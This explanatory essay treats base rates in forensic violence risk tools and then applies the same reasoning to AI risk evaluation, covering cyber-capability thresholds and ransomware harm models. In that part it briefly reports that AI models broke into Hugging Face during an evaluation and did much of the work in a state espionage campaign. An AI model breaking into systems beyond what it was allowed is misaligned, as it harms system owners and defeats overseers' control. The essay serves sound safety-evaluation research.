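Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their fellow psychologists tended to treat a test's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, a confusion that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes. The assessment in the example has a sensitivity of 90%, but at a 5% base rate only 45 of the 140 people it flags, or 32%, will be violent.

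Slobogin estimates that predicting no violence at all would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group, but he points out that this is useless to a court that wants to find the most dangerous people. Meehl and Rosen's comparison of totals treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, predicting no violence in the 5% example scores 450 (50 × 9) and the assessment 140 (5 × 9 + 95), where lower is better. The assessment also separates people with a 32% chance of violence from people with a 0.6% chance, which helps in deciding whom to supervise.

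Results that look good can be hard to interpret when the outcome is very rare. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* describes a screening tool for patients leaving hospital that uses sex, age, previous convictions, and alcohol and drug abuse. Of the 2,359 patients below the cut-off, 2,353 had no conviction for violence within a year, so the tool was correct for more than 99% of them. But only about 1% of the patients above the cut-off had such a conviction, so a tool that cleared everybody would also have been correct about 99% of the time. The researchers then recalculated the results for base rates of up to 10%. The share of flagged patients who would be violent rose markedly, and the tool was still correct for more than 95% of those it cleared.

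### Moving a VRAG category to another population

Bayes' rule can estimate the probability of violence for someone in category 7 of the VRAG in a population where violence is rarer. A base rate of 31% is odds of 0.31 / 0.69, or 0.45. The 55% rate in category 7 is odds of 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. Being in category 7 therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In a population with a 10% base rate, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.30, a probability of about 23%.

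The table applies the same calculation to the other categories, with Zurich's base rate as well.

| Category | Published rate (base rate 31%) | Multiplier | If the base rate is 18% | If the base rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.19 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.30 | 6% | 3% |
| 4 | 17% | 0.46 | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 35% | 1.2 | 21% | 12% |
| 6 | 44% | 1.7 | 28% | 16% |
| 7 | 55% | 2.7 | 37% | 23% |
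| 8 | 76% | 7.0 | 61% | 44% |

Within the Canadian sample, this is arithmetic. About 21% of the men who were violent again were in category 7, compared with 8% of those who were not, and the multiplier is the ratio of these two shares. The multiplier applies to another population only if this ratio is the same there. Harris and Rice (2013), who both helped to develop the VRAG, describe Bayes' theorem in *Bayes and Base Rates* as a relationship between proportions "within a single 'experiment'".

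The ratio may change if the new population is less violent for reasons the VRAG already measures. If its men are older and have fewer convictions, fewer of them will reach category 7, but those who do may be just as dangerous as the Canadians in that category were. The published 55% would then be right, and lowering it to 23% would count age and criminal record twice. If the VRAG's items explain none of the difference in violence, 23% is the better estimate. The correct figure will often be between the two.

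Lower scores do not seem to explain the lower rate of violence in Zurich. The mean score there was 4.9, which falls in category 5, the same category as the median man in the Canadian sample. This favours lowering the probabilities. But Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the investigation is open, so some of the difference in rates may come from how the two countries keep records. Courts had also ordered therapy for 64% of the Zurich men. If therapy prevented violence mainly among the highest scorers, it would have brought their multipliers closer to 1.

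The calculation fails in the top and bottom categories. Category 9 has a published rate of 100%, which gives an infinite multiplier and so a probability of 100% for any population. The results from Zurich contradict this. The lowest category has a published rate of 0%, which gives a multiplier of zero and so a probability of 0%, but Rossegger and colleagues cite a later study in which 17% of the people in that category were violent.

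A review of many instruments suggests that multipliers carry over approximately. Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk by structured risk assessment instruments*, collected results for 13,045 people in 57 samples. For each additional percentage point of violence among people not rated high risk, the odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7%, which compounds to roughly a doubling over ten points. If an instrument's multipliers stayed exactly the same, a rise from 10% to 20% in the lower-risk group would multiply the high-risk group's odds by 2.25, which is close to that doubling.

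### Why good ranking says nothing about the cut-off

The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people, so halving every probability in the VRAG's table would not change its AUC. The AUC also stays the same when violence becomes rarer, as long as violent and non-violent people score as they did before, because it compares one violent person with one non-violent person, however many there are of each. The VRAG could therefore rank the Zurich men fairly well even though its probabilities were wrong by an average of about 21 percentage points per category.

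The right cut-off depends on the base rate and the costs of the two errors, and the AUC reflects neither. If missing a violent man is three times as bad as a false alarm, intervention is worthwhile above a 25% chance of violence. According to the table, a hospital with a 31% base rate should then intervene from category 5 upwards, a score of 0 or more. The cut-off should be 7 (the bottom of category 6) at a base rate of 18% and 21 (the bottom of category 8) at 10%, though the tool's AUC could be the same in all three places.

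### How actuarial tools adjust

Static-99R, the instrument for men who have committed sexual offences, has separate tables for different kinds of sample. One table comes from routine samples of men who were not specially selected from the correctional system, and another comes from men the authorities had already identified as having high risk and high treatment needs. A given score generally corresponds to a higher probability of reoffending in the high-risk table. As an invented example, suppose a score doubles the odds of reoffending. If the base rate is 8% in the routine group and 20% in the high-risk group, a man with that score has a 15% probability of reoffending by the routine table and 33% by the high-risk table.

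Assessors disagree about which table to use, especially when a state wants to detain a man after his sentence. Those who favour the high-risk table can argue that officials have already selected him, partly for reasons that the ten items do not cover, so the routine table would understate his risk. Those who favour the routine table can reply that some of the officials' reasons, such as earlier sexual offences, already count in his score. They can also object that letting the assessor choose brings back the discretion that an actuarial tool is supposed to remove. The prosecution will usually prefer the high-risk table and the defence the routine one, and Murrie's experiment on adversarial allegiance suggests that some experts will choose the table that suits the side that hired them. Using a single table would not solve the problem, because reoffending rates for the same Static-99R scores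 vary across samples, as a meta-analysis by Helmus and others (2012), cited by Singh and colleagues, found.

Another solution is to recalibrate the tool locally. Researchers keep the items and weights, score a group of local people, follow them for several years and replace the published probabilities with the rates observed in that group. Slobogin describes an instrument with six risk groups, ranging from about 5% to 30%. Its estimates come with confidence intervals and often use data from the jurisdiction. Rossegger and colleagues suggest similar local norms for the VRAG. They note earlier reports that its probabilities do not hold in Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom or the United States.

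A full local table needs many cases. The Zurich study included only 37 men who were violent again, too few for a reliable rate in each category. A simpler method is to multiply all the published odds by one number so that the average fits the local base rate. For Zurich that number is about 0.49, which produces the 18% column in the table above. This method requires only the local base rate, but it assumes that the multipliers also hold in the local population. Even the base rate may be hard to find, since Singh and colleagues knew of no resource where practitioners could look up local rates by type of violence and patient group.

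Courts do not always insist on local data. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case that Slobogin discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the results of a sentencing instrument but warned them that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. The court also accepted the developer's claim to trade secrecy, which made it harder for defendants to find out whose data the developer had used to set the norms.

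Base rates also change over time. Around 2009, the developers of Static-99 issued new norms because men in more recent samples were reoffending less often than the original tables implied. Base rates also depend on the length of the forecast. Many instruments give probabilities over several years, while detention before trial is usually much shorter, and Slobogin argues that such figures do not answer the legal question in those cases. A 30% probability over five years is of little use for estimating the risk over the next three months, which is probably far lower.

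### What does "high risk" mean?

The HCR-20 attaches no probability to its ratings, so the base rate enters the assessment, if at all, through the rater's own sense of how common violence is. The rater may have formed that sense in one kind of workplace. A man who seems low risk compared with the other patients in a secure hospital may be more likely to become violent than a "high-risk" patient at a community clinic.

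Singh and colleagues compared how often people rated high risk were actually violent in different samples. They converted each result to a yearly rate.

| Instrument | Kind | Samples | Lowest yearly rate | Highest yearly rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20 | SPJ | 9 | 5% | 100% | 41% |
| SAVRY (for young people) | SPJ | 9 | 4% | 100% | 39% |
| SARA (for violence against partners) | SPJ | 3 | 17% | 23% | 19% |
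| VRAG, score of 14 or more | Actuarial | 10 | 7% | 75% | 22% |
| Static-99, score of 6 or more | Actuarial | 9 | 3% | 14% | 7% |

These ranges exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers divided each violence rate by the length of the follow-up and capped the result at 100%. Follow-ups lasted from less than a month to 16 years. If 10% of patients on a ward are violent in one month, this method gives a yearly rate of 100%, although many of the patients might never be violent. Also, some studies counted only convictions, while others counted incidents inside a hospital. But across all the instruments, half the samples had yearly rates below 6.5% or above 19%, and sampling error explained little of the variation.

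The VRAG figures also count against actuarial tools. A score of 14 or more puts a man in category 7 or above wherever he is assessed, but the violence rate among such men varied more than tenfold, so a fixed scoring rule does not ensure that the same score indicates the same risk.

After adjustment for other differences, people rated high risk by actuarial tools had 25% lower odds of violence than people rated high risk by SPJ. This does not show that SPJ raters are better at finding violent people. Singh and colleagues think it more likely that they set their own actuarial cut-offs too low to match what SPJ raters mean by "high".

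### Do raters neglect base rates?

SPJ relies on raters to adjust for the population they are assessing, but Quinsey (2010), in *Improving decision accuracy where base rates matter*, concludes that they do not do this well. He reports that lay people in simulated tasks and professionals making real predictions both seem insensitive to the base rate of violent reoffending. Quinsey helped to develop the VRAG, so he is not neutral about professional judgement, but psychologists have found the same neglect in many other experiments.

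Telling people the base rate helps in some studies and not in others. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* notes that people in some experiments used base rates when the experimenter supplied them, but that even irrelevant ones then influenced their answers. The lay people in Lin and colleagues' experiment did much worse than the actuarial tool even when they knew the base rate. *Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople and Experts* (2026), a more recent study of actuarial assessments, found that the information improved both groups' risk estimates.

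None of these studies directly tests whether trained HCR-20 raters neglect base rates. A rater who has worked for years in one hospital may have a fairly good sense of how often its patients become violent. The danger of neglecting base rates is greater when the rater moves to a different setting.

People who receive a rating must also interpret it as a likelihood. *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes an experiment in which mock jurors severely overestimated a defendant's likelihood of violence when they heard only that he was at "medium risk" or only what interventions he needed. For jurors who received numbers, adding base-rate examples and visual aids did not further change how they saw the risk. How the expert presented the risk did not affect jurors' decisions about sentencing or release, so the practical effect of the misunderstanding is unclear.

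An SPJ rater could reduce these problems by starting from a base rate and explaining each departure from it. *Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments* (2013) models prison violence among nearly 2,000 imprisoned capital murderers from their age, education, earlier imprisonment and gang membership. A clinician can use the result as a starting point and then consider the particular defendant. This is close to using an actuarial tool with an override, which has a poor record, so the rater would need good reasons for moving far from the starting point.

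### A wrong number or a vague word?

Defenders of SPJ can say that a rating of "high risk" at least avoids false precision. A court that hears "55%" may not realise that the figure comes from men who left one Canadian hospital decades ago. If the base rate is really 10%, the court may detain a man whose chance of violence is closer to 23%. A rater who says "high" and explains what could lead the man to violence gives the court useful information without relying on the Canadian base rate. For choosing treatment or supervision, the explanation may matter more than the exact probability.

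Supporters of actuarial tools can reply that a judge who is given a word instead of a number must still estimate how likely violence is when deciding whether to detain someone. The mock jurors who heard only "medium risk" made estimates that were far too high. Researchers can also check a published number, as they did in Zurich, but nobody may notice if an HCR-20 rater's private idea of "high" is far from the true rate.

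The reply is convincing for decisions that depend on how likely violence is, provided that someone has checked the numbers against local outcomes. Practitioners can't judge this likelihood with either method unless they have a reasonable estimate of the local base rate. Singh and colleagues ask whether practitioners without one should classify people as high risk at all.

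## What can replace a base rate when the harm has not yet happened?

A hospital that lacks a local rate of violence can follow its own patients for a few years and measure one. AI developers cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, and they lack two rates. They do not know how often models of the current generation have a dangerous capability, or how often a model with that capability leads to severe harm after release. If the harm cannot happen without the capability, the two multiply:

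P(severe harm) = P(capability) × P(severe harm, if the model has the capability)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a 1% chance per year that a model with that ability leads to an attack. The chance of an attack is then 1 in 1,000 per year. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide evidence only about the 10%. The 1% depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get past the safeguards and what other obstacles they face.

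### How much assurance does a cleared test give?

Even the evidence about capability needs a starting probability, because a test result only adjusts the odds that the model has the capability. If a hypothetical rule-out test had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same as the assessment of the 1,000 psychiatric patients, a negative result would divide those odds by nine under Bayes' rule.

| Probability before the test | If the test clears the model | If the test flags the model |
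|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |

Every row uses the same test and cut-off, but a cleared model in the last row is over forty times as likely to be dangerous as one in the first. A developer who keeps the same cut-off for each stronger generation of models therefore gets less assurance each time a model scores below it.

A clear result gives less assurance when the starting probability is higher, and this can change the decision. If missing a dangerous capability is 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, a developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A clear result is then enough to leave them off only if the starting probability is below about 8%, so it is enough at 2% but not at 20%. If the starting probability is 50%, a clear result would lower it to 0.2% only if the test missed 1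 dangerous model in 490 instead of 1 in 10, with the same specificity.

### Continuity with earlier models

Experts already use earlier models to set starting probabilities. One AI safety researcher, commenting on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, basically agreed that the model was below the relevant thresholds, but would have been much less sure from the card alone. The researcher relied heavily on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that the model was continuous with its predecessors and not a big increase in scale. Another commenter replied that Opus 4.5 may have had much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) than earlier Opus models. If so, the assumption of continuity was weaker than it seemed.

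A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes this reasoning more exact. Suppose each generation gains 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and experts think the dangerous level is 16 points above the last model. If gains follow a normal distribution, the next model has a 7% chance of reaching that level. If it gains the average 10 points, its successor has an 84% chance. After a clear result on the rule-out test above, the two probabilities would fall to 0.8% and 37%. The starting probability can therefore rise quickly even when progress is steady. However, nobody knows where on an index the dangerous level is.

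Progress may not be steady either. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Over a year, task length would increase by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second, so a developer's forecast depends heavily on which trend it extends.

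The Frontier Model Forum, in *The AI Security Landscape*, disagrees that there has been a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, which was largely right. But a general skill can improve as forecast while a dangerous one appears quickly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collect results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack in ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times. Some of that difference may be luck, given so few attempts, but the average number of steps was still a poor guide to whether a model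 could finish.

### The record of deployed models and past attacks

Developers can also learn from models already in use. METR, for example, treated months without credible reports of trouble as evidence about Opus 4.6. Such a record supports only a weak upper limit on the risk. If 20 comparable models have gone into use and none has led to a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per model, at 95% confidence. The earlier models were also weaker than the one under review, and many had safeguards that may have prevented harm. Some harm may also be delayed, since someone who began planning an attack with a model's help last year may not be ready yet.

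Historical rates of attack can help estimate how often a capability leads to harm. Cybercrime provides plenty of data. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and an estimate that worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. These rates mostly come from attacks made with little help from AI, so a developer has to estimate how much a new model would change them. They also go out of date. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to update their models of cyber threats regularly as new kinds of attack appear and the balance between attackers and defenders shifts.

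### Turning a benchmark score into a yearly loss

SaferAI has tried to combine historical rates with expert estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

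One of the nine covers ransomware gangs of about ten people. They get into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt the systems and demand money. The researchers first estimated the harm without AI. They started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks using rented ransomware, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of this size. They estimated that 80 of these gangs attack small and medium-sized companies, that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 of the 32 get in through software flaws. They also estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts per year.

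To succeed, a gang must complete every step of the attack. The researchers estimated the chance of each step, assuming that the gang had completed the one before:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% |
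| Encrypting systems and disabling backups | 80% |

With two more steps, exploring the network and sending the data out, the product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only around 30% of victims pay the ransom. The yearly harm is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The estimate multiplies the chances of success at each step, so AI adds most to the harm when it helps with a step where gangs often fail. Raising the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75% would increase the yearly harm by half, whereas making data collection certain to succeed would increase it by only 11%.

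To add AI to the model, the researchers ranked tasks from two benchmarks by difficulty. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Each expert imagines an AI that can solve every task up to a certain level of difficulty, and estimates how often a gang with that AI would succeed at a given step. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Experts also estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. For ransomware, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine gave initial estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave final ones.

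A computer then draws one value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of yearly harm instead of a single figure.

The work takes experts weeks or months, so they did it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with an AI that had the best benchmark results of October 2025:

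| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15.1% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total yearly harm | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 200 |

These totals cannot be compared directly with the $102 million, which is a simple product of best guesses.

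The range for the total is much wider than the range for any one quantity. If the errors in the four quantities are independent, and *R* is the ratio in the last column, the ratios combine roughly as

ln *R*(total) = √[(ln *R*₁)² + (ln *R*₂)² + (ln *R*₃)² + (ln *R*₄)²]

which gives about 200, close to the simulated result. If all four errors went in the same direction, the ratio would be the product of the four, about 29,000. Errors could well be shared, because an expert who underrates AI at one step may underrate it at the others. The simulation allows for some of this by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert.

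Human experts also expected AI to increase the total harm from ransomware much more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. One human expert's estimate for a quantity with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline, much as people neglect base rates when predicting violence. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI would reduce harm. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and less skewed ranges than those in the baseline. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

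No outcome data connect a benchmark score to a gang's success rate, so the most important link in the calculation is expert opinion. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, SaferAI concedes that relying on two benchmarks is probably the project's main limitation, and that some experts considered the tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate. A critic there guesses that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. The critic may be right about accuracy, since nobody has shown that multiplying nine uncertain estimates is more accurate than making one. But two experts who disagree about a single figure for total harm may not know why, whereas estimating each step lets them find the one they disagree about and look for data on it.

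### Adding other kinds of evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a wider range of evidence, including attempts by hired testers to misuse a model, in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables leading into it. SaferAI's models are simple examples. The paper applies the idea to phishing, where AI may make messages more realistic, tailor them to the victim and automate the sending, while defenders use AI to detect them.

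An invented example shows how evidence changes such a network. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model can tailor phishing messages well. People click on 10% of well-tailored messages and 4% of ordinary ones, so the expected click rate is 8.2%. Researchers then send 100 of the model's messages to volunteers, who click on nine. That result is about eleven times as likely if the model can tailor messages well, so the probability that it can rises from 70% to 96%, and the expected click rate rises to 9.8%. A developer can add more results one at a time without asking experts to redo the whole estimate. However, the initial 70% was a judgement, and the estimate will stay close to it if the developer has little data.

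### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Developers also need a risk model if they are to derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The same model can help them choose safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

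In the ransomware model, suppose a regulator accepts up to $100 million a year of extra harm from these gangs. If AI affects only their chance of success, that chance can rise from 6.4% to about 12.7% before the extra harm exceeds the limit. The developer would set the capability threshold at the benchmark task where experts expect gangs to reach 12.7%. If AI also lets each gang make 50% more attempts, the gangs would reach the limit at a success rate of 8.4%, so the threshold would have to be at an easier task. But the estimated harm has a 200-fold range, so experts could justify a threshold almost anywhere on the benchmark.

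Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. It would also help direct safety money to where it reduces risk most. But they admit that a company that has to meet a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates of its risk. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and how cautious to be about uncertainty. For these reasons they want risk limits to inform, but not determine, capability thresholds and release decisions.

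Companies have made only limited progress on this. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. Magic, a smaller developer, sets a numerical threshold, which a model crosses if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. That number measures the attacker's costs, not the harm to victims. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones".

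Anterola and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to apply the proposal. They estimate that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risk, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. They chose most of the inputs themselves for illustration, and they acknowledge that the law's $1 billion applies to a single incident while their estimate covers a year.

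They based their proposed threshold on capability, and did not derive it from this calculation or from a risk limit. A model would cross it by completing the whole attack on the simulated network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They chose this criterion because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. They say the threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed.

One lucky run can also be enough to meet the threshold, although the threshold was designed to prevent this. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the type of interval chosen, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25%. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. More attempts would narrow that uncertainty, but success also rises with the amount of computation a model may use, so an attacker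 with more computation might succeed where the testers did not.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

In cybersecurity, developers are beginning to see real incidents. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, Anthropic found that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-backed group. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that incidents of criminal misuse are numerous and increasing rapidly, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud.

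A base rate has to count the cases in which nothing happened, and a list of incidents leaves those out. An actuarial tool for AI models would need each model's scores before release, the conditions of its release and a record of what harm it later caused, if any. Far fewer frontier models have comparable scores than there were men in the VRAG's original sample.

Counting attempted attacks instead of models would provide far more cases. Researchers could record which model an attacker used, its score on a test such as the simulated network, and whether the attack succeeded. With enough cases, they could replace the experts' guesses about each step with observed rates. But as Murray and colleagues point out, attackers rarely reveal how they work, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and failed attempts are especially hard to find. Researchers would also have to separate deliberate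 misuse from accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where no criminal was using the model.

Such a tool would first predict ordinary crimes, because those are common. Catastrophic attacks are much rarer, but a few of them could account for a large part of the total harm. A good table for ransomware would be little help in estimating the chance that an attack disables a power grid.

For biological weapons there are almost no past outcomes from which to estimate a base rate. If three years pass without an AI-assisted attack, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. To show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the world would have to go about 30,000 years without an attack. SaferAI's method has a similar problem because it estimates how much AI increases an existing level of harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the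 risk is a different problem when a kind of attack does not yet occur. If no novice has ever attempted a certain attack, multiplying the number of attempts by ten still gives zero, so experts have to guess the new number directly.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biology is too limited to support even a minimum threshold. Cybersecurity is therefore much closer to an actuarial tool, at least for common attacks. In biology, developers can measure parts of the problem through uplift trials and combine experts' ratings by a fixed formula, as Meehl recommended. But the formula's weights would also come from the experts, and nobody could check its probabilities against actual outcomes.

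## Can figures about a group say anything about one person?

The VRAG has a record of past cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for biological catastrophes. Some forensic psychologists doubt that even such a record supports a probability for one person. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke put this objection in mathematical form. They re-analysed the published results of the VRAG and Static-99 and concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. If they are right, the same problem affects doctors and insurers, who also apply group rates to individuals.

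### From the group to Jones

Hart, Michie and Cooke set out the reasoning behind an actuarial result as a syllogism. In the samples used to build a test, 52% of the people in one score category were later violent. Jones scores in that category. Therefore, Jones's risk is similar to that of the people in it.

They saw two sources of error. Group error arises because the test's developers studied only a sample, so the true rate among everyone with such a score may not be 52%. Individual error is the uncertainty about whether Jones himself will be violent, which they thought must be much larger than the group error. They gave the example of an opinion poll in which 54% of 500 voters favour one candidate. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the candidate will win, but not that a voter picked at random will vote for her.

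They measured group error with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The formula, published by Wilson in 1927, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the rate in the sample, *n* is the number of people in it and *z* is 1.96. In category 7 of the VRAG, 41 of 74 men were violent again, so *p* is 0.55 and the interval runs from 44% to 66%. To measure individual error, they left *p* at 0.55 and set *n* to 1.

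| VRAG category | Men | Violent again | Group interval | "Individual" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |

The two group intervals are far apart, but the individual ones almost coincide. Hart, Michie and Cooke took this to mean that the VRAG cannot distinguish one man's risk from another's.

They described these as ten-year rates, but Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, correctly calls them seven-year rates. MacDonald reproduces a table from the VRAG manual that gives both, and all nine rates match the seven-year column. The mistake does not affect the argument about intervals, but a court that took the 55% for category 7 as a ten-year rate would underestimate the risk, because the ten-year rate is 64%.

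### What happens when *n* is 1

Wilson's *n* is the number of people whose outcomes the researchers observed. For category 7 it is 74, whether they apply the result to one new man or to a thousand. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, objected that the formulae "just don't mean anything" with 1 in place of *n*. The violence rate in a sample of one man can only be 0% or 100%, so it cannot be 55%.

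Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that the formula does not work for a sample of one, even with a possible result. Suppose a man's true risk is 20%. If he is not violent, the 95% interval is 0–79%, which includes 20%. If he is violent, it is 21–100%, which does not. The interval therefore includes his true risk only 80% of the time.

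Setting *n* to 1 also makes the interval at least 79 percentage points wide, whatever the tool's results, so a tool that had never made a mistake would look almost as imprecise as a worthless one. For example, all nine men in the VRAG's highest category were violent again, but the formula gives each of them an interval of 21–100%.

Hart, Michie and Cooke's own example shows the same problem. A player draws one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. Over 10,000 games, he can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single game, they set *n* to 1, obtained an interval of 12–99%, and concluded that he cannot be highly confident of winning or losing. That is true, but he still knows that his chance of winning is exactly 75%, because three-quarters of the cards are not diamonds. Mossman comments that the wide interval would suit a player who knew nothing about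 decks and somehow learned from a single draw that a quarter of the card was a diamond.

In *Authors' reply* (2007), Hart, Michie and Cooke admitted that their method was improvised. They said they had been forced to use it because the tools' developers had not used statistical methods that would allow a direct calculation. They also argued that their conclusion did not depend on the method, because the margins of error for individuals were either large or else unknown or incalculable, and responsible professionals could not accept either.

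An interval for what Jones will do would be no more useful. He will either be violent or not, so any range that covers 95% of the possibilities must include both outcomes unless his risk is below 5% or above 95%. A test that sorted people into one group with a 10% risk and another with a 90% risk would be very useful to courts, yet both groups would have the same interval, from "no" to "yes".

The VRAG's developers, Harris, Rice and Quinsey, also replied, in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008). They argued that the right measure of precision is how much a man's score would vary if someone assessed him again. By that measure, the chance that his score is wrong by more than one category is below 5%. But this measures the reliability of the score, and a man's score can be stable while his risk remains uncertain. Even an error of one category can matter, as it did for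 the 25-year-old in the earlier example. They also argued, more practically, that someone must decide whether to release a patient, and that refusing to use the best available evidence makes that decision worse.

### The fair price of a single bet

Mossman uses a story about pennies to explain how a group rate can guide a decision about one case. Two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies, some minted in Denver and the rest in Philadelphia. Their brother draws a penny and tells them which jar it came from, and they bet on where it was minted. One sister names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the penny is from Denver, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. After each bet, the penny goes back in its jar.

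After 618 draws, the sisters' results match the VRAG's original sample. Jar 7 has produced 41 Denver pennies in 74 draws, so a ticket that pays $1 if its next coin is a Denver penny is worth about 55 cents. If one sister sets the price at 70 cents, the other will sell her the ticket and gain 15 cents on average, and at 40 cents the other will buy it for the same average gain. The group rate therefore determines the fair price of a single bet, even though neither sister can predict the next coin.

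Uncertainty about the jar's true proportion does not change that price. If the proportion were equally likely to be 44% or 66%, the chance of a Denver penny would be

0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.55

A wider range with the same average would give the same price. The range still matters to someone deciding whether to collect more data first, because more draws could move the estimate further when the range is wider.

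Small samples need care, so one sister estimates the proportion of Denver pennies in each jar as (*r* + ½) / (*n* + 1), where *r* is the number of Denver pennies in *n* draws. Nine Denver pennies in nine draws then give an estimate of 95% instead of 100%, and none in eleven draws gives 4% instead of 0%. The same correction would make the VRAG's estimates for its extreme categories more believable.

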